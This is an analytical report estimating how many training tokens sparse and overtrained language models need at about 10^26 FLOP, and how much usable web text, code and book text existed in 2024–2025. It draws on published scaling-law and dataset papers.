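Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about one expert in 32 per token. The experts that a token doesn't use still store things the model has learned, and other tokens will use them.

A developer can make a sparse model more capable by adding more experts, since idle experts add almost no compute. In the loss formula, this shrinks the size penalty, A/N^α, for a given number of active parameters N. Extra active parameters then lower the loss by less than before, while extra text lowers it by the same amount, so the best use of a fixed compute budget shifts towards text. With the exponents from Epoch AI's refit, halving A would multiply the optimal number of tokens by 2.6.

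Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple reported this shift in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). They trained models at five compute budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP and varied the share of idle experts from zero to 98%. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total number of parameters rose and the best number of active parameters fell, which means training on more tokens for the same compute.

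### Nesov's estimate

Around the time OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Vladimir Nesov estimated that a compute-optimal sparse model at 10^26 FLOP would have 260 to 370 billion active parameters and train on 45 to 65 trillion tokens. The estimate assumes 120 tokens per active parameter if the model uses one expert in 8, and 240 if it uses one in 32. C = 6ND then gives:

- One expert in 8: D = √(120 × 10^26/6) = 4.5 × 10^13 tokens, and N = D/120 = 3.7 × 10^11
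- One expert in 32: D = √(240 × 10^26/6) = 6.3 × 10^13 tokens, and N = D/240 = 2.6 × 10^11

The arithmetic holds up, so the result depends on the ratios of 120 and 240 tokens per parameter. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov gets them by multiplying the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found for Llama 3 by 3 and by 6. Nesov read those two factors off a chart by Abnar and colleagues.

Both steps involve guesswork. Meta's 40 tokens per parameter may be about twice too high, for the reasons Czech and colleagues found. Starting from 20 instead gives 32 to 45 trillion tokens. The factors of 3 and 6 come from runs on different text with at most a hundred-thousandth of the compute. Nesov assumes they stay the same at any scale.

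Abnar and colleagues did not state a token ratio, but their fitted loss formula gives smaller factors than the chart. At 10^21 FLOP, its optimum is about 28 tokens per parameter for a dense model, 49 per active parameter with one expert in 8 active, and 58 with one in 32. The sparse figures are 1.8 and 2.1 times the dense one. They assume that the share of active parameters equals the share of active experts, which is only roughly true. The formula can't settle the question at 10^26 FLOP, because it puts the dense optimum there at about half a token per parameter, which is absurdly low.

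### Other sparse scaling laws

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, 2025) measured the optimum directly for sparse and dense models on the same data, using budgets from 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The sparse design activates 4 of 64 experts, plus one that every token uses. For a budget of C FLOP, the optimal number of tokens was 5.22 × C^0.4905 for sparse models and 15.26 × C^0.4578 for dense ones. Extrapolated to 10^26 FLOP, these formulas give 30 trillion tokens for the sparse model, with about 560 billion active parameters, and 12 trillion tokens for the dense one. The sparse model's optimal token count is 1.6 times the dense model's at the top of the tested range and 2.4 times at 10^26 FLOP.

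These figures are somewhat ambiguous. Tian and colleagues define model size as the operations per token in one forward pass, but they multiply it by tokens to get total training compute, which is correct only if model size also includes the backward pass. Taking the definition literally would lower the two results to 17 and 7 trillion tokens but hardly change the ratio between them.

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend. It fitted one formula to more than 280 training runs of models with 1 to 32 experts, where each token uses a single expert. At 10^20 FLOP, going from a dense model to 32 experts raises the optimal number of tokens by a factor of 2.6, from 9.7 to 24.9 billion. At 10^22 FLOP, the factor is only 1.5. If the trend continues, the two optima are equal near 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 10^26 FLOP the 32-expert model's optimum is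 lower, at 4.1 trillion tokens against 7.4 trillion for the dense model.

That reversal is probably an artefact of extrapolating the fit so far. The largest listed run with 32 experts used about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of 10^26.

The newest of these laws comes from Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) at Amazon. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, they trained sparse models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and again found that the best number of active parameters falls as sparsity rises. At 10^26 FLOP, their formula gives about 12 trillion tokens for a model with 95% of its parameters idle, twice as many as for a model with half of them idle. They warn that their data do not determine most of the coefficients individually, so the 12 trillion figure deserves little weight.

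| Fit | Sparse design | Denser model at 10^26 FLOP (trillion tokens) | Sparse model at 10^26 FLOP (trillion tokens) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, from a chart by Abnar and colleagues | 1 expert in 8 | 26 | 45 | 1.7 times |
| Nesov, from the same chart | 1 expert in 32 | 26 | 63 | 2.4 times |
| Tian and colleagues | 4 experts in 64, plus 1 shared | 12 | 30 | 2.4 times |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 95% of parameters idle | 6 (half idle) | 12 | 2.0 times |
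| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 expert in 32 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 0.6 times |

The sparse estimates differ by a factor of 15, but much of this comes from their baselines. Most of these teams wanted to compare architectures, and their small runs are a poor guide to the dense optimum at 10^26 FLOP, which the Chinchilla and Llama studies measured with far more compute. The increases over these baselines agree better, at 1.7 to 2.4 times in all but the fit by Ludziejewski and colleagues. Applying that range to the rule of thumb's 18.3 trillion tokens gives roughly 30 to 45 trillion. Nesov's upper figure of 65 trillion requires both a very sparse model and Meta's uncorrected ratio.

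Larger runs may favour sparser models, which would raise the figure. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), by researchers at Tencent and the University of Macau, reports that the best share of active parameters falls as models grow. Sarkar and colleagues found that greater sparsity always lowers the loss for a given number of operations, but that very sparse models use chips less efficiently, which favours less sparse ones. In their example, four servers running for five days could not finish a 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP run if more than 96% of the parameters were idle.

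### A higher optimum is not a higher minimum

A sparse model does not necessarily need more text than a dense one to reach the same quality. Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters (17.5 billion in total) and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss using about a seventh of the compute.

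A developer with 18 trillion tokens and 10^26 FLOP would probably still do better with a sparse model than with a dense one, but would miss part of the gain that more text would have brought. Repeating text makes up less of the shortfall for sparse models. In small-scale tests by Jha, Li and colleagues (*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026), repetition began to hurt the performance of sparse models at 4 repetitions and of dense ones at about 8.

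OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's architecture. If the model is sparse, its compute-optimal token count is about twice the figure for a dense model. A fourfold error in the compute estimate would change the token count by about the same factor.

### Overtraining

Overtraining means using a smaller model and more text than is compute-optimal. At fixed compute, raising the ratio r by a factor k multiplies the tokens by √k and divides the parameters by √k. Starting from r = 20 at 10^26 FLOP:

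- k = 5: 18.3 × 2.24 = 41 trillion tokens, and 410 billion parameters
- k = 10: 18.3 × 3.16 = 58 trillion tokens, and 290 billion parameters

| Training compute (FLOP) | r = 20 | r = 100 (k = 5) | r = 200 (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10^25 | 14.6 | 33 | 46 |
| 10^26 | 18.3 | 41 | 58 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 25.8 | 58 | 82 |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | 39 | 88 | 124 |

The entries are trillions of training tokens for a dense model. The effects of sparsity and overtraining compound. Nesov has suggested that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, was a sparse model trained with 10^26 FLOP at ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. By the same arithmetic, it would have processed 140 to 200 trillion tokens, including repeats. His suggestion is speculative, since OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's compute, and 10^26 FLOP would be nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4.

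Developers overtrain smaller models because they take less compute per token to serve to users. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds the compute for serving to the compute for training. Serving takes 2N operations per token, so the total is 6ND plus 2N times the number of tokens served. Serving has used as much compute as training once a model has handled three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 55 trillion for the compute-optimal dense model at 10^26 FLOP.

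Sardana and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, to the same loss, cuts the total compute for training and serving by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens served, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that these calculations use the faulty Chinchilla coefficients, so the exact savings are unreliable, but training a smaller model on more text would certainly still save compute in these cases.

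Sardana and colleagues also tested whether so much text still helps a small model. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only the smallest model went beyond 1,000. The loss kept falling as the ratio rose. But formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla formula essentially was, overestimate how much extra text lowers the loss at very high ratios.

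Overtraining produces the largest token figures in this subject, but developers choose it to save money later. A developer short of text could overtrain less, so a 10^26 FLOP run does not need 41 or 58 trillion tokens. OpenAI may have overtrained less with GPT-4.5. It charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and Nesov infers that GPT-4.5 was roughly compute-optimal and GPT-4o heavily overtrained. Prices also reflect profit margins and demand, so the price gap is only suggestive evidence.

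### What too little text costs

Suppose a developer has 10^26 FLOP and half the text that the optimum requires. To use all the compute in a single pass, it has to double the parameters. Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data gives an estimate of the damage:

1. At the optimum of 16.4 trillion tokens and 1.02 trillion parameters, the size penalty is 0.0321 and the text penalty 0.0306, for a total of 0.0627.
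2. Halving the tokens multiplies the text penalty by 2^0.3658 = 1.289, which makes it 0.0394.
3. Doubling the parameters divides the size penalty by 2^0.3478 = 1.273, which makes it 0.0253.
4. The new total is 0.0646, about 3.1% higher.

A 3.1% rise in this total is easier to interpret as a loss of compute. If a developer always trains at the optimum, the total penalty falls as C^-0.178, where C is compute and 0.178 is αβ/(α+β). Optimal training would therefore give a penalty of 0.0646 with 1.031^(-1/0.178) = 0.84 of the original budget. Having half the text raises the penalty about as much as losing 16% of the compute.

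The same steps for other amounts of text give:

| Tokens, relative to the optimum | Tokens (trillions) | Parameters (trillions) | Size penalty | Text penalty | Total | Equivalent loss of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 2.1 | 8.1 | 0.0156 | 0.0654 | 0.0810 | 76% |
| One quarter | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.0198 | 0.0507 | 0.0706 | 49% |
| One half | 8.2 | 2.0 | 0.0253 | 0.0394 | 0.0646 | 16% |
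| Optimum | 16.4 | 1.0 | 0.0321 | 0.0306 | 0.0627 | 0% |
| 2.2 times (k = 5) | 37 | 0.45 | 0.0425 | 0.0228 | 0.0653 | 20% |
| 3.2 times (k = 10) | 52 | 0.32 | 0.0480 | 0.0201 | 0.0680 | 37% |

Training on less text than is optimal wastes compute, and the waste grows gradually with the shortfall, so these numbers don't show the "data wall" that people often talk about. Training on half the optimal number of tokens wastes little compute, while training on a quarter wastes about half. DeepMind got a working model from Gopher even though the refit puts the optimum for its compute at about 1.3 trillion tokens, more than four times what DeepMind used. By this estimate, the shortfall wasted about half of Gopher's compute.

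With 8.2 trillion tokens read once, the text penalty stays at 0.0394 however large the model becomes, so the total penalty can't fall below that. A compute-optimal run would need about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, 14 times 10^26, to get its total penalty that low. Up to that level of performance, a developer can keep improving the model by making it bigger, with diminishing returns.

The larger model also costs more to serve, which may matter more than the wasted training compute. With half the text, the developer ends up with a model of 2 trillion parameters. A compute-optimal run with 84% of the compute would reach the same loss with 0.93 trillion, so each answer costs about 2.2 times as much as it would from the smaller model. With a quarter of the text, each answer costs about 5.6 times as much. A developer that expects heavy use might reasonably train a smaller model and use the leftover compute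 for something else.

### How far to trust the formula

The largest models used to fit the formula had 16 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of the optimum here. Having half the text instead of all of it changes the loss by only about 0.002. Even the formula that Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted to their own small runs was typically off by about 0.004 on held-out runs, so we shouldn't expect to predict the loss of a 10^26 FLOP run to within 0.002.

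The percentages are more robust than the losses because A, B and E cancel out, leaving only the exponents α and β. They are also the same at any budget. The exponents that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all 47 of their runs are much lower, at 0.18 and 0.24. With those, training on half the text wastes 10% of the compute instead of 16%, and training on a quarter wastes 34% instead of 49%. Adding an overall exponent, as Videau and colleagues did, would not change the percentages for given values of α and β, because it rescales both penalties together.

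The estimates for severe shortages are less certain. Training on a quarter of the optimal text means using about one token per parameter, and Ludziejewski and colleagues found that their formula fitted worse below that ratio.

The estimate of the optimum is a bigger source of error. A developer with 10^26 FLOP and 10 trillion unique tokens who doesn't repeat any data would waste about 8% of the compute if the optimum is 16.4 trillion tokens, as in the refit, and about 31% if it is 28 trillion, as in Meta's reported law. For a sparse model with an optimum of 45 trillion, the same exponents give about 54%, although nobody has checked that they apply to sparse models.

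## How much usable web text was there?

Most of the text in a large training run comes from the web, so the supply depends mainly on how much of the web is worth training on. Estimates of the raw web run to hundreds of trillions of tokens, far more than the 18 trillion a dense model needs at 10^26 FLOP or the 30 to 45 trillion a sparse one needs. But the largest cleaned English collections hold only 15 to 24 trillion tokens, and much of that is repeated text.

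### Pages, bytes and tokens

The best-known estimate of the raw stock comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). Villalobos, Ho and colleagues started from the number of pages in Google's index. To estimate this, they took 100 words whose frequency on web pages they knew from a large sample and looked up how many results Google reports for each. For example, if a word appears on 1% of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median of their 100 estimates was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

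(The result counts are shaky. Google's interface for programmers reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page does for the same words, and Villalobos and colleagues used the higher numbers.)

An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, which gives:

250 × 10^9 pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 4.4 × 10^14 tokens

That is 438 trillion tokens, but the published estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it probably comes from how they handled uncertainty. They gave each input a range and simulated the product many times. The median of a product equals the product of the medians if each input is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor, but these inputs are lopsided. The page count could be 2.5 times lower than its median or 4.8 times higher.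 A token could be as short as 2 bytes but no longer than 5, and shorter tokens mean more of them. Both push the simulated total up. The difference is small compared with the interval, whose top is 16 times its bottom.

Researchers outside the big companies can't use Google's index, so they use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages saved in periodic crawls since 2007. It holds more than 250 billion saved pages (coincidentally also the estimate for Google's index), but many are repeat copies from the same address. Villalobos and colleagues count 75 billion distinct addresses. At 7,000 bytes a page and 4 bytes a token, these come to 131 trillion tokens, close to their estimate of 130 trillion.

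Epoch AI also estimated that people have put about 3,100 trillion tokens of text online in total, including private messages and text on closed platforms such as Facebook. It thinks developers are unlikely to use the private text at scale, for legal reasons and because competing companies hold different parts of it.

### Getting the text out of the page

A saved web page is mostly code, menus and advertisements, so a program called an extractor is used to pull out the text. Stricter extractors keep less. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) ran one over every Common Crawl snapshot from before 2023 and got 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents, including repeat visits to the same pages. That is 1,200 tokens per document, while Epoch AI's figures imply 1,750. At 1,200 tokens each, Common Crawl's 75 billion distinct addresses would hold about 90 trillion tokens instead of 130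 trillion.

Even good extractors differ in how much text they recover from the same pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, a paper from Nvidia, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) compared two extractors on the same 13 crawls, with the same filters and after removing duplicates. One yielded 994 billion tokens and the other 1,380 billion, and the researchers judged the quality of the text about equal. *AICC* (2025) describes an extractor that is itself a small language model, which yielded 17% more text than a standard one after identical cleaning. A developer with better tools can therefore get noticeably more text from the same pages than the public corpora suggest.

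### Removing copies

Common Crawl revisits pages. According to *Krutrim LLM* (2024), a typical crawl has about 3 billion pages, of which 2 billion were already in earlier crawls. Different sites also carry the same text, such as mirrored pages, syndicated news and standard legal notices.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, describes in unusual detail what each step removed. The team started with 101 crawls, up to September 2024, and finished with 24 trillion tokens of English.

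| Step | Documents left (billions) | Share lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawls | 248.4 | |
| Drop exact copies within each crawl | 168.7 | 32% |
| Drop exact copies across all crawls | 91.7 | 46% |
| Drop near-copies within each crawl | 70.5 | 23% |
| Keep only English | 34.8 | 51% |
| Drop low-quality pages | 23.6 | 32% |

Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can give each document a short fingerprint and look for matches. Near-copies, such as the same article with a different footer, need a method called MinHash. The version in Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, works on every run of five consecutive words in a document. It computes 112 fingerprint numbers from these runs, in 14 groups of 8, so that two documents agree on any one number with a probability equal to the share of five-word runs they have in common. If two documents agree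 on all 8 numbers in at least one group, they count as copies. For documents with a similarity of s, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The chance is 5% for documents that are half alike, 77% for documents that are three-quarters alike, and almost 100% for documents that are 90% alike.

The last step, choosing where to look for near-copies, affects the size of the corpus more than anything else. The Essential AI team looked only within each crawl, so if a page changed slightly between 2019 and 2021, both versions are in its 24-trillion-token corpus.

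Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues got 36 trillion tokens of English from 96 web crawls after basic filtering. Removing near-copies within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens, and removing them across all the crawls instead left 4 trillion.

They kept the 20-trillion-token version because models trained on it did better than models trained on samples from the 4-trillion-token version, which did hardly better than models trained on text with all its copies. To find out why, they took one crawl from 2013 and compared the text that the global removal of copies had kept with the text it had discarded. The kept text was worse, with more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting. Presumably good pages stay online and turn up in many crawls while junk appears only once, so keeping a single copy of everything gives junk as much weight as good pages.

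The result is about how often a model should see good text, since the smaller version contains the same good pages, just once each. On average, the 20 trillion tokens contain each piece of text about five times, so one pass over them resembles five passes over a dataset of 4 trillion, although the longest-lived pages are repeated most. The relevant number for unique tokens, U, is therefore much nearer 4 trillion than 20 trillion.

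The amount of usable web text was probably a little above 4 trillion tokens. MinHash removes some text that isn't duplicated. When two documents are three-quarters alike, it discards one of them, including the quarter that differs. It also groups documents in chains, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, it keeps only one of the three, even if A and C have little in common.

### What the public corpora hold

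Other corpora show the same split. Su, Kong and colleagues removed near-copies across all 99 of their crawls and had 4.4 trillion tokens of English left. They added 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model had written by rephrasing some of the pages, which are new text only in a loose sense. They also estimated that DCLM-baseline, the corpus that Li, Fang and colleagues recommend, has 1.0 trillion unique tokens out of 3.8 trillion, and that FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, has 0.2 trillion out of 1.3 trillion. *Zyda-2* (2024) describes removing near-copies from these two corpora separately and also reports that about 80% of each was duplicated.

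The Allen Institute for AI took a middle course for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a starting set of 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024. Filtering for language and quality left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies across all crawls reduced that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. The team then cut long passages that recurred in different documents, which removed another 14% of the text and left 8.1 trillion tokens. But it searched for near-copies only within each of 32 separate portions of the data. If the team divided the documents at random, most pairs of near-copies landed in different portions and both survived, so 8.1 trillion is somewhat too high as a count of unique text.

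| Corpus | Crawls | Tokens (trillions) | Treatment of near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Pool | 89 | 240, all languages | Keeps them all |
| RedPajama-V2 | 84 | 30 | Labels copies but keeps them |
| Essential-Web | 101 | 24 | Drops them within each crawl |
| FineWeb | 96 | 15 | Drops them within each crawl |
| Olmo 3 web pool | 104 | 8.1 | Drops them within 32 portions |
| Nemotron-CC, without rephrased text | 99 | 4.4 | Drops them across all crawls |
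| DCLM-baseline | 89 | 3.8 | Leaves many; 1.0 without them |

The last five are English corpora. In the last step of building FineWeb, extra quality filters removed 5 trillion tokens. If those filters would have removed the same proportion of the globally deduplicated version, FineWeb has about 3 trillion unique tokens.

The bigger English corpora therefore span a six-fold range in size mainly because they use different definitions of a duplicate and, to a lesser extent, of junk. They all start from nearly the same crawls, so the range doesn't reflect much disagreement about how large the web is.

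### How much is good enough?

Epoch AI estimates with 95% confidence that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is usable. It bases this range on two results.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, used simple rules to build a corpus of 5 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl. They blocked 4.6 million domains and dropped pages with too much repetition or too many symbols. About 48% of documents remained after they extracted the text and kept only English, 23% after the quality rules, and a little over 10% after they removed duplicates. Models trained on this text alone did better than models trained on The Pile, a collection that mixes web pages with curated sources. Many researchers had assumed that web text was worse than curated text, even when carefully cleaned.

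The other result comes from 2023 experiments by Marion and colleagues, as described by Villalobos and colleagues. Marion's team took Common Crawl text that ordinary filters had already cut to 20% of its original size, and ranked it by how well a language model could predict it. Their models did best when they discarded half of it, leaving 10% of the original. The discarded half seemed to add nothing that a developer couldn't get by repeating the better half.

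The range of 10% to 40% is an informed guess, because those figures can't be calculated from these results. Villalobos and colleagues also read RefinedWeb loosely. They put the loss from its quality rules at about 30%, while Penedo, Malartic and colleagues report losing around half of the remaining documents. Both figures could be right if the first counts tokens, since short pages are more likely to fail the rules.

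The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 20%, and 20% of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion tokens. Epoch AI usually quotes a larger figure, an "effective stock" of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. That figure already includes a factor of 2 to 5 for training on the same text more than once, so adjusting it again for repetition would count the repetition twice.

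In 2022 Epoch AI had estimated the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens, because it assumed that about half of a good dataset had to be books, papers and other curated writing. Dropping that assumption after the RefinedWeb result raised the estimate fivefold. The rest of the increase came from allowing for text to be repeated in training.

The corpora that people have since built offer a test of the 10 to 40%. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English. If other languages survive cleaning equally well, dividing an English corpus by 0.45 gives a rough total for all languages, which can be compared with the 130 trillion tokens in Common Crawl:

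- Nemotron-CC: 4.4 ÷ 0.45 = 9.8 trillion, or 8% of the total
- Olmo 3: 8.1 ÷ 0.45 = 18 trillion, or 14%
- Essential-Web: 24 ÷ 0.45 = 53 trillion, or 41%

This range almost exactly matches Epoch AI's, but its upper end counts near-copies from different crawls as separate text. For unique tokens, the yield looks more like 8 to 14%. Epoch AI's percentage is also slightly mismatched with the totals it is applied to, because it is a share of deduplicated text, while the 130 and 510 trillion count pages with different addresses, and two addresses can carry the same article. So 100 trillion is more likely too high than too low.

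Stricter filters would lower all of these numbers, and whether a developer should use such filters depends on the length of the run. Li, Fang and colleagues scored pages with a classifier that favours clear answers and explanations. Models trained on the best 10% of pages averaged 41.0 on 22 tasks, compared with 39.8 for the best 15% and 38.7 for the best 20%. But each model trained on only 138 billion tokens, and the pool was so large that the best 10% still provided plenty of text. For a run of 18 trillion tokens, the same filter would force the developer to repeat the remaining text many times.

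Su, Kong and colleagues designed their corpus for long runs and filtered much less. Only 0.55 trillion of their 4.4 trillion tokens earned their top quality label, and 3.1 trillion were of medium quality or better. Even so, a model trained on a trillion tokens, most of them from the whole corpus, scored 53.0% on MMLU, where a similar model using DCLM-baseline scored 53.4%. Average results over ten tests were slightly better. They had about four times as much unique text for practically the same quality. This is good evidence that middling web pages are usable, at least when the best ones are in the mix too. (Repeating the best pages is the alternative to accepting middling ones, and *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found no benefit from removing the near-copies in DCLM-baseline.)

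### Private crawlers

These corpora don't show what text OpenAI or Google had. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and Google has its search index. If the index really holds 250 billion pages, it is 3.3 times the size of Common Crawl, measured by distinct addresses.

It is unclear how much usable text the extra pages would add. Epoch AI assumes that Common Crawl is a representative sample of the indexed web, in which case 3.3 times the pages would contain 3.3 times the usable text. If a crawler visits the most linked and most popular sites first, however, later pages would yield less and less usable text. On the other hand, a company with its own crawler can choose what to fetch, return to good sites more often, and use a better extractor. The multiple for a large developer is probably between 1 and 3.3, but no public evidence narrows that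 range.

### Sites that block crawlers

A website can publish a robots.txt file listing which pages each crawler should avoid. Compliance is voluntary. The Olmo 3 team, for example, obeyed these files when it collected academic papers, and didn't bypass paywalls. A site can block one company's crawler and admit another's, so blocking may affect a well-known AI developer more than it affects Common Crawl.

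Blocking affects only later visits, though, so a developer keeps what it has already collected. Of the 252.6 billion documents the Olmo 3 team started with, about 200 billion came from crawls before 2023. Later crawls did not get smaller, despite sites' efforts to keep crawlers out. The 15 crawls of 2023 and 2024 added about 53 billion documents, an average of 3.5 billion each, compared with 2.2 billion for the earlier ones.

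A rough calculation suggests that blocking could have made the stock only about 7% smaller by then. If a third of the pages in each new crawl are new, as in *Krutrim LLM*, those 15 crawls brought in about 18 billion new pages. If blocking kept out a quarter of the new pages that would otherwise have come in, 6 billion are missing, and Common Crawl would have had 81 billion distinct addresses instead of 75 billion.

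New text kept arriving in 2025. FineWeb had grown from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), although that count includes near-copies from different crawls. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens of web pages collected up to October 2025, along with code, PDFs and machine-written text.

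Page counts don't show whether quality has fallen. News sites and large forums have more reason to block crawlers than spam sites do, so the missing pages may well be better than the ones that replaced them. That would reduce a model's knowledge of recent events more than the total supply of text. For a run in 2024 or early 2025, blocking probably mattered much less than the treatment of near-copies, which changes the count by a factor of five.

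### Three figures for the supply

The figures below are for unique web tokens that a developer could have used in 2024 or 2025. The same figures are close enough for both years because Villalobos and colleagues expect the indexed web to grow by no more than 10% a year.

| Case | Unique usable web tokens | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 trillion | English only, from Common Crawl, with near-copies removed across all crawls |
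| Middle | 30 trillion | All languages, from a private crawl larger than Common Crawl, with filtering like Olmo 3's |
| High | 100 trillion | All languages, from the whole indexed web, with 20% of it usable |

The low figure is the best supported, since two teams built corpora this way and got 4 and 4.4 trillion tokens. Rounding up to 5 trillion allows for later crawls and for text that MinHash discards needlessly. This figure is pessimistic for a company like OpenAI, which has its own crawler and sells its models to people who speak other languages.

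The middle figure of 30 trillion tokens assumes that a private crawl covers half of Google's index, which is a guess. Olmo 3's methods would give 18 trillion tokens for all of Common Crawl's languages. Common Crawl has 75 billion pages and half of Google's index would be 125 billion, so the private crawl would give 18 × 125/75 = 30 trillion tokens. A developer with only Common Crawl would have 18 trillion, and one with the entire index would have 60 trillion.

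The high figure is Epoch AI's central estimate without the allowance for repetition. To reach it, a developer would need a crawl on the scale of Google's, with a larger share of good text than anyone has shown to remain after near-copies are removed. An even higher estimate, 40% of the indexed web, would give 200 trillion tokens, but the only corpus with a yield near 40% reaches that yield by keeping near-copies.

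## How much did code, books, papers and transcripts add?

The web figures of 5, 30 and 100 trillion tokens cover ordinary pages but leave out PDF files, most source code and books, and nearly all speech. A developer in 2024 or 2025 could probably have got between 2 and 13 trillion unique tokens from these sources. Several times more existed, but most of it belonged to a single company, cost too much to collect or was on private machines.

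### Code

Most public source code is on GitHub, where programmers store and share their projects, but many of the files there are copies. ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack* describes a download of 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct.

That download became the first version of The Stack, an open dataset of code. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) built the second version from the 2023 holdings of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. They took the latest state of each GitHub project and got 775 billion tokens. In *The Stack v3*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, describes a new crawl of 224 million projects that finished in August 2025. Cleaning left 15.9 terabytes, or about 4.9 trillion tokens at 3.2 bytes each.

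| Stage | The Stack v2 (2023) | The Stack v3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After removing near-copies | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| After quality filters and size caps | 2.0 TB | 15.9 TB |
| Tokens for training | 0.78 trillion | 4.9 trillion |

Most of the sixfold increase in retained GitHub code over two years came from discarding less. By Hugging Face's figures, the raw collection grew only 1.7-fold. The share that survived the removal of near-copies rose from 48% to 87%, and the share of the remainder that survived filtering rose from 6% to 16%.

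The older figure is almost certainly too low as a count of usable code. Lozhkov and colleagues cut Java from 480 to 200 gigabytes and JavaScript from 277 to 200 to keep them from dominating the mix. The third version also checks suspected copies against each other before discarding any, which avoids some needless losses of the kind MinHash causes on web pages. But the 4.9 trillion figure is for GitHub in August 2025. In the summer of 2024, halfway between the two raw collections, the same methods would have yielded about 3.8 trillion.

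Both versions leave out code under restrictive licences. A developer who ignored licences would have had more code, though Lozhkov and colleagues describe the volume of such code as relatively low. They also trained on 138 billion tokens of additional data, but the count here includes only the code because the additional data includes Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and maths pages that a web crawl already contains.

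The stock of private code is much larger. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) cites estimates that people have written 1 to 3 trillion lines of code. At 10 tokens a line, that is 10 to 30 trillion tokens, but most of this code is inside companies or has been lost.

Code can make up only part of a general model's training data. It made up 17% of Llama 3's training mix. At that share, 0.78 trillion tokens of code, each used once, would be enough for a training run of 4.6 trillion tokens, and 4.9 trillion would be enough for a run of 29 trillion.

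### Books

Converting a count of books into tokens requires the average length of a book. The best measurement comes from *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025), which covers the volumes that Google had scanned for Harvard Library since 2006. The catalogue lists 1,075,899 volumes, which hold 248 billion tokens by GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 231,000 per volume. About 71,000 of these volumes have practically no text, so the rest average 247,000 tokens.

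Educating Silicon assumes 90,000 words per book, which is 112,500 tokens, less than half the Harvard average. Both figures are reasonable for their own kind of book. Harvard's volumes run to nearly 400 pages, most of those with a known date appeared between 1820 and 1920, and 13% are on law. Scanning errors probably add some tokens too, by breaking up words. The longer average suits library scans, and the shorter one suits modern e-books:

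- Every title ever published: 180 million × 112,500 ≈ 20 trillion tokens
- Google Books: 40 million × 247,000 ≈ 9.9 trillion tokens
- The largest shadow libraries, which offer pirated books for download: 31 million × 112,500 ≈ 3.5 trillion tokens
- The pirated books that Anthropic downloaded: 7 million × 112,500 ≈ 0.8 trillion tokens

The first three counts come from Educating Silicon. No one holds all the titles ever published. Google's scans are probably the largest collection held by one company, and Educating Silicon reports no known case of an outsider copying them. Some of the 40 million will be duplicates. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that 3.8% of Harvard's volumes were near-copies of others, and the share is probably higher across all the libraries that lent books to Google.

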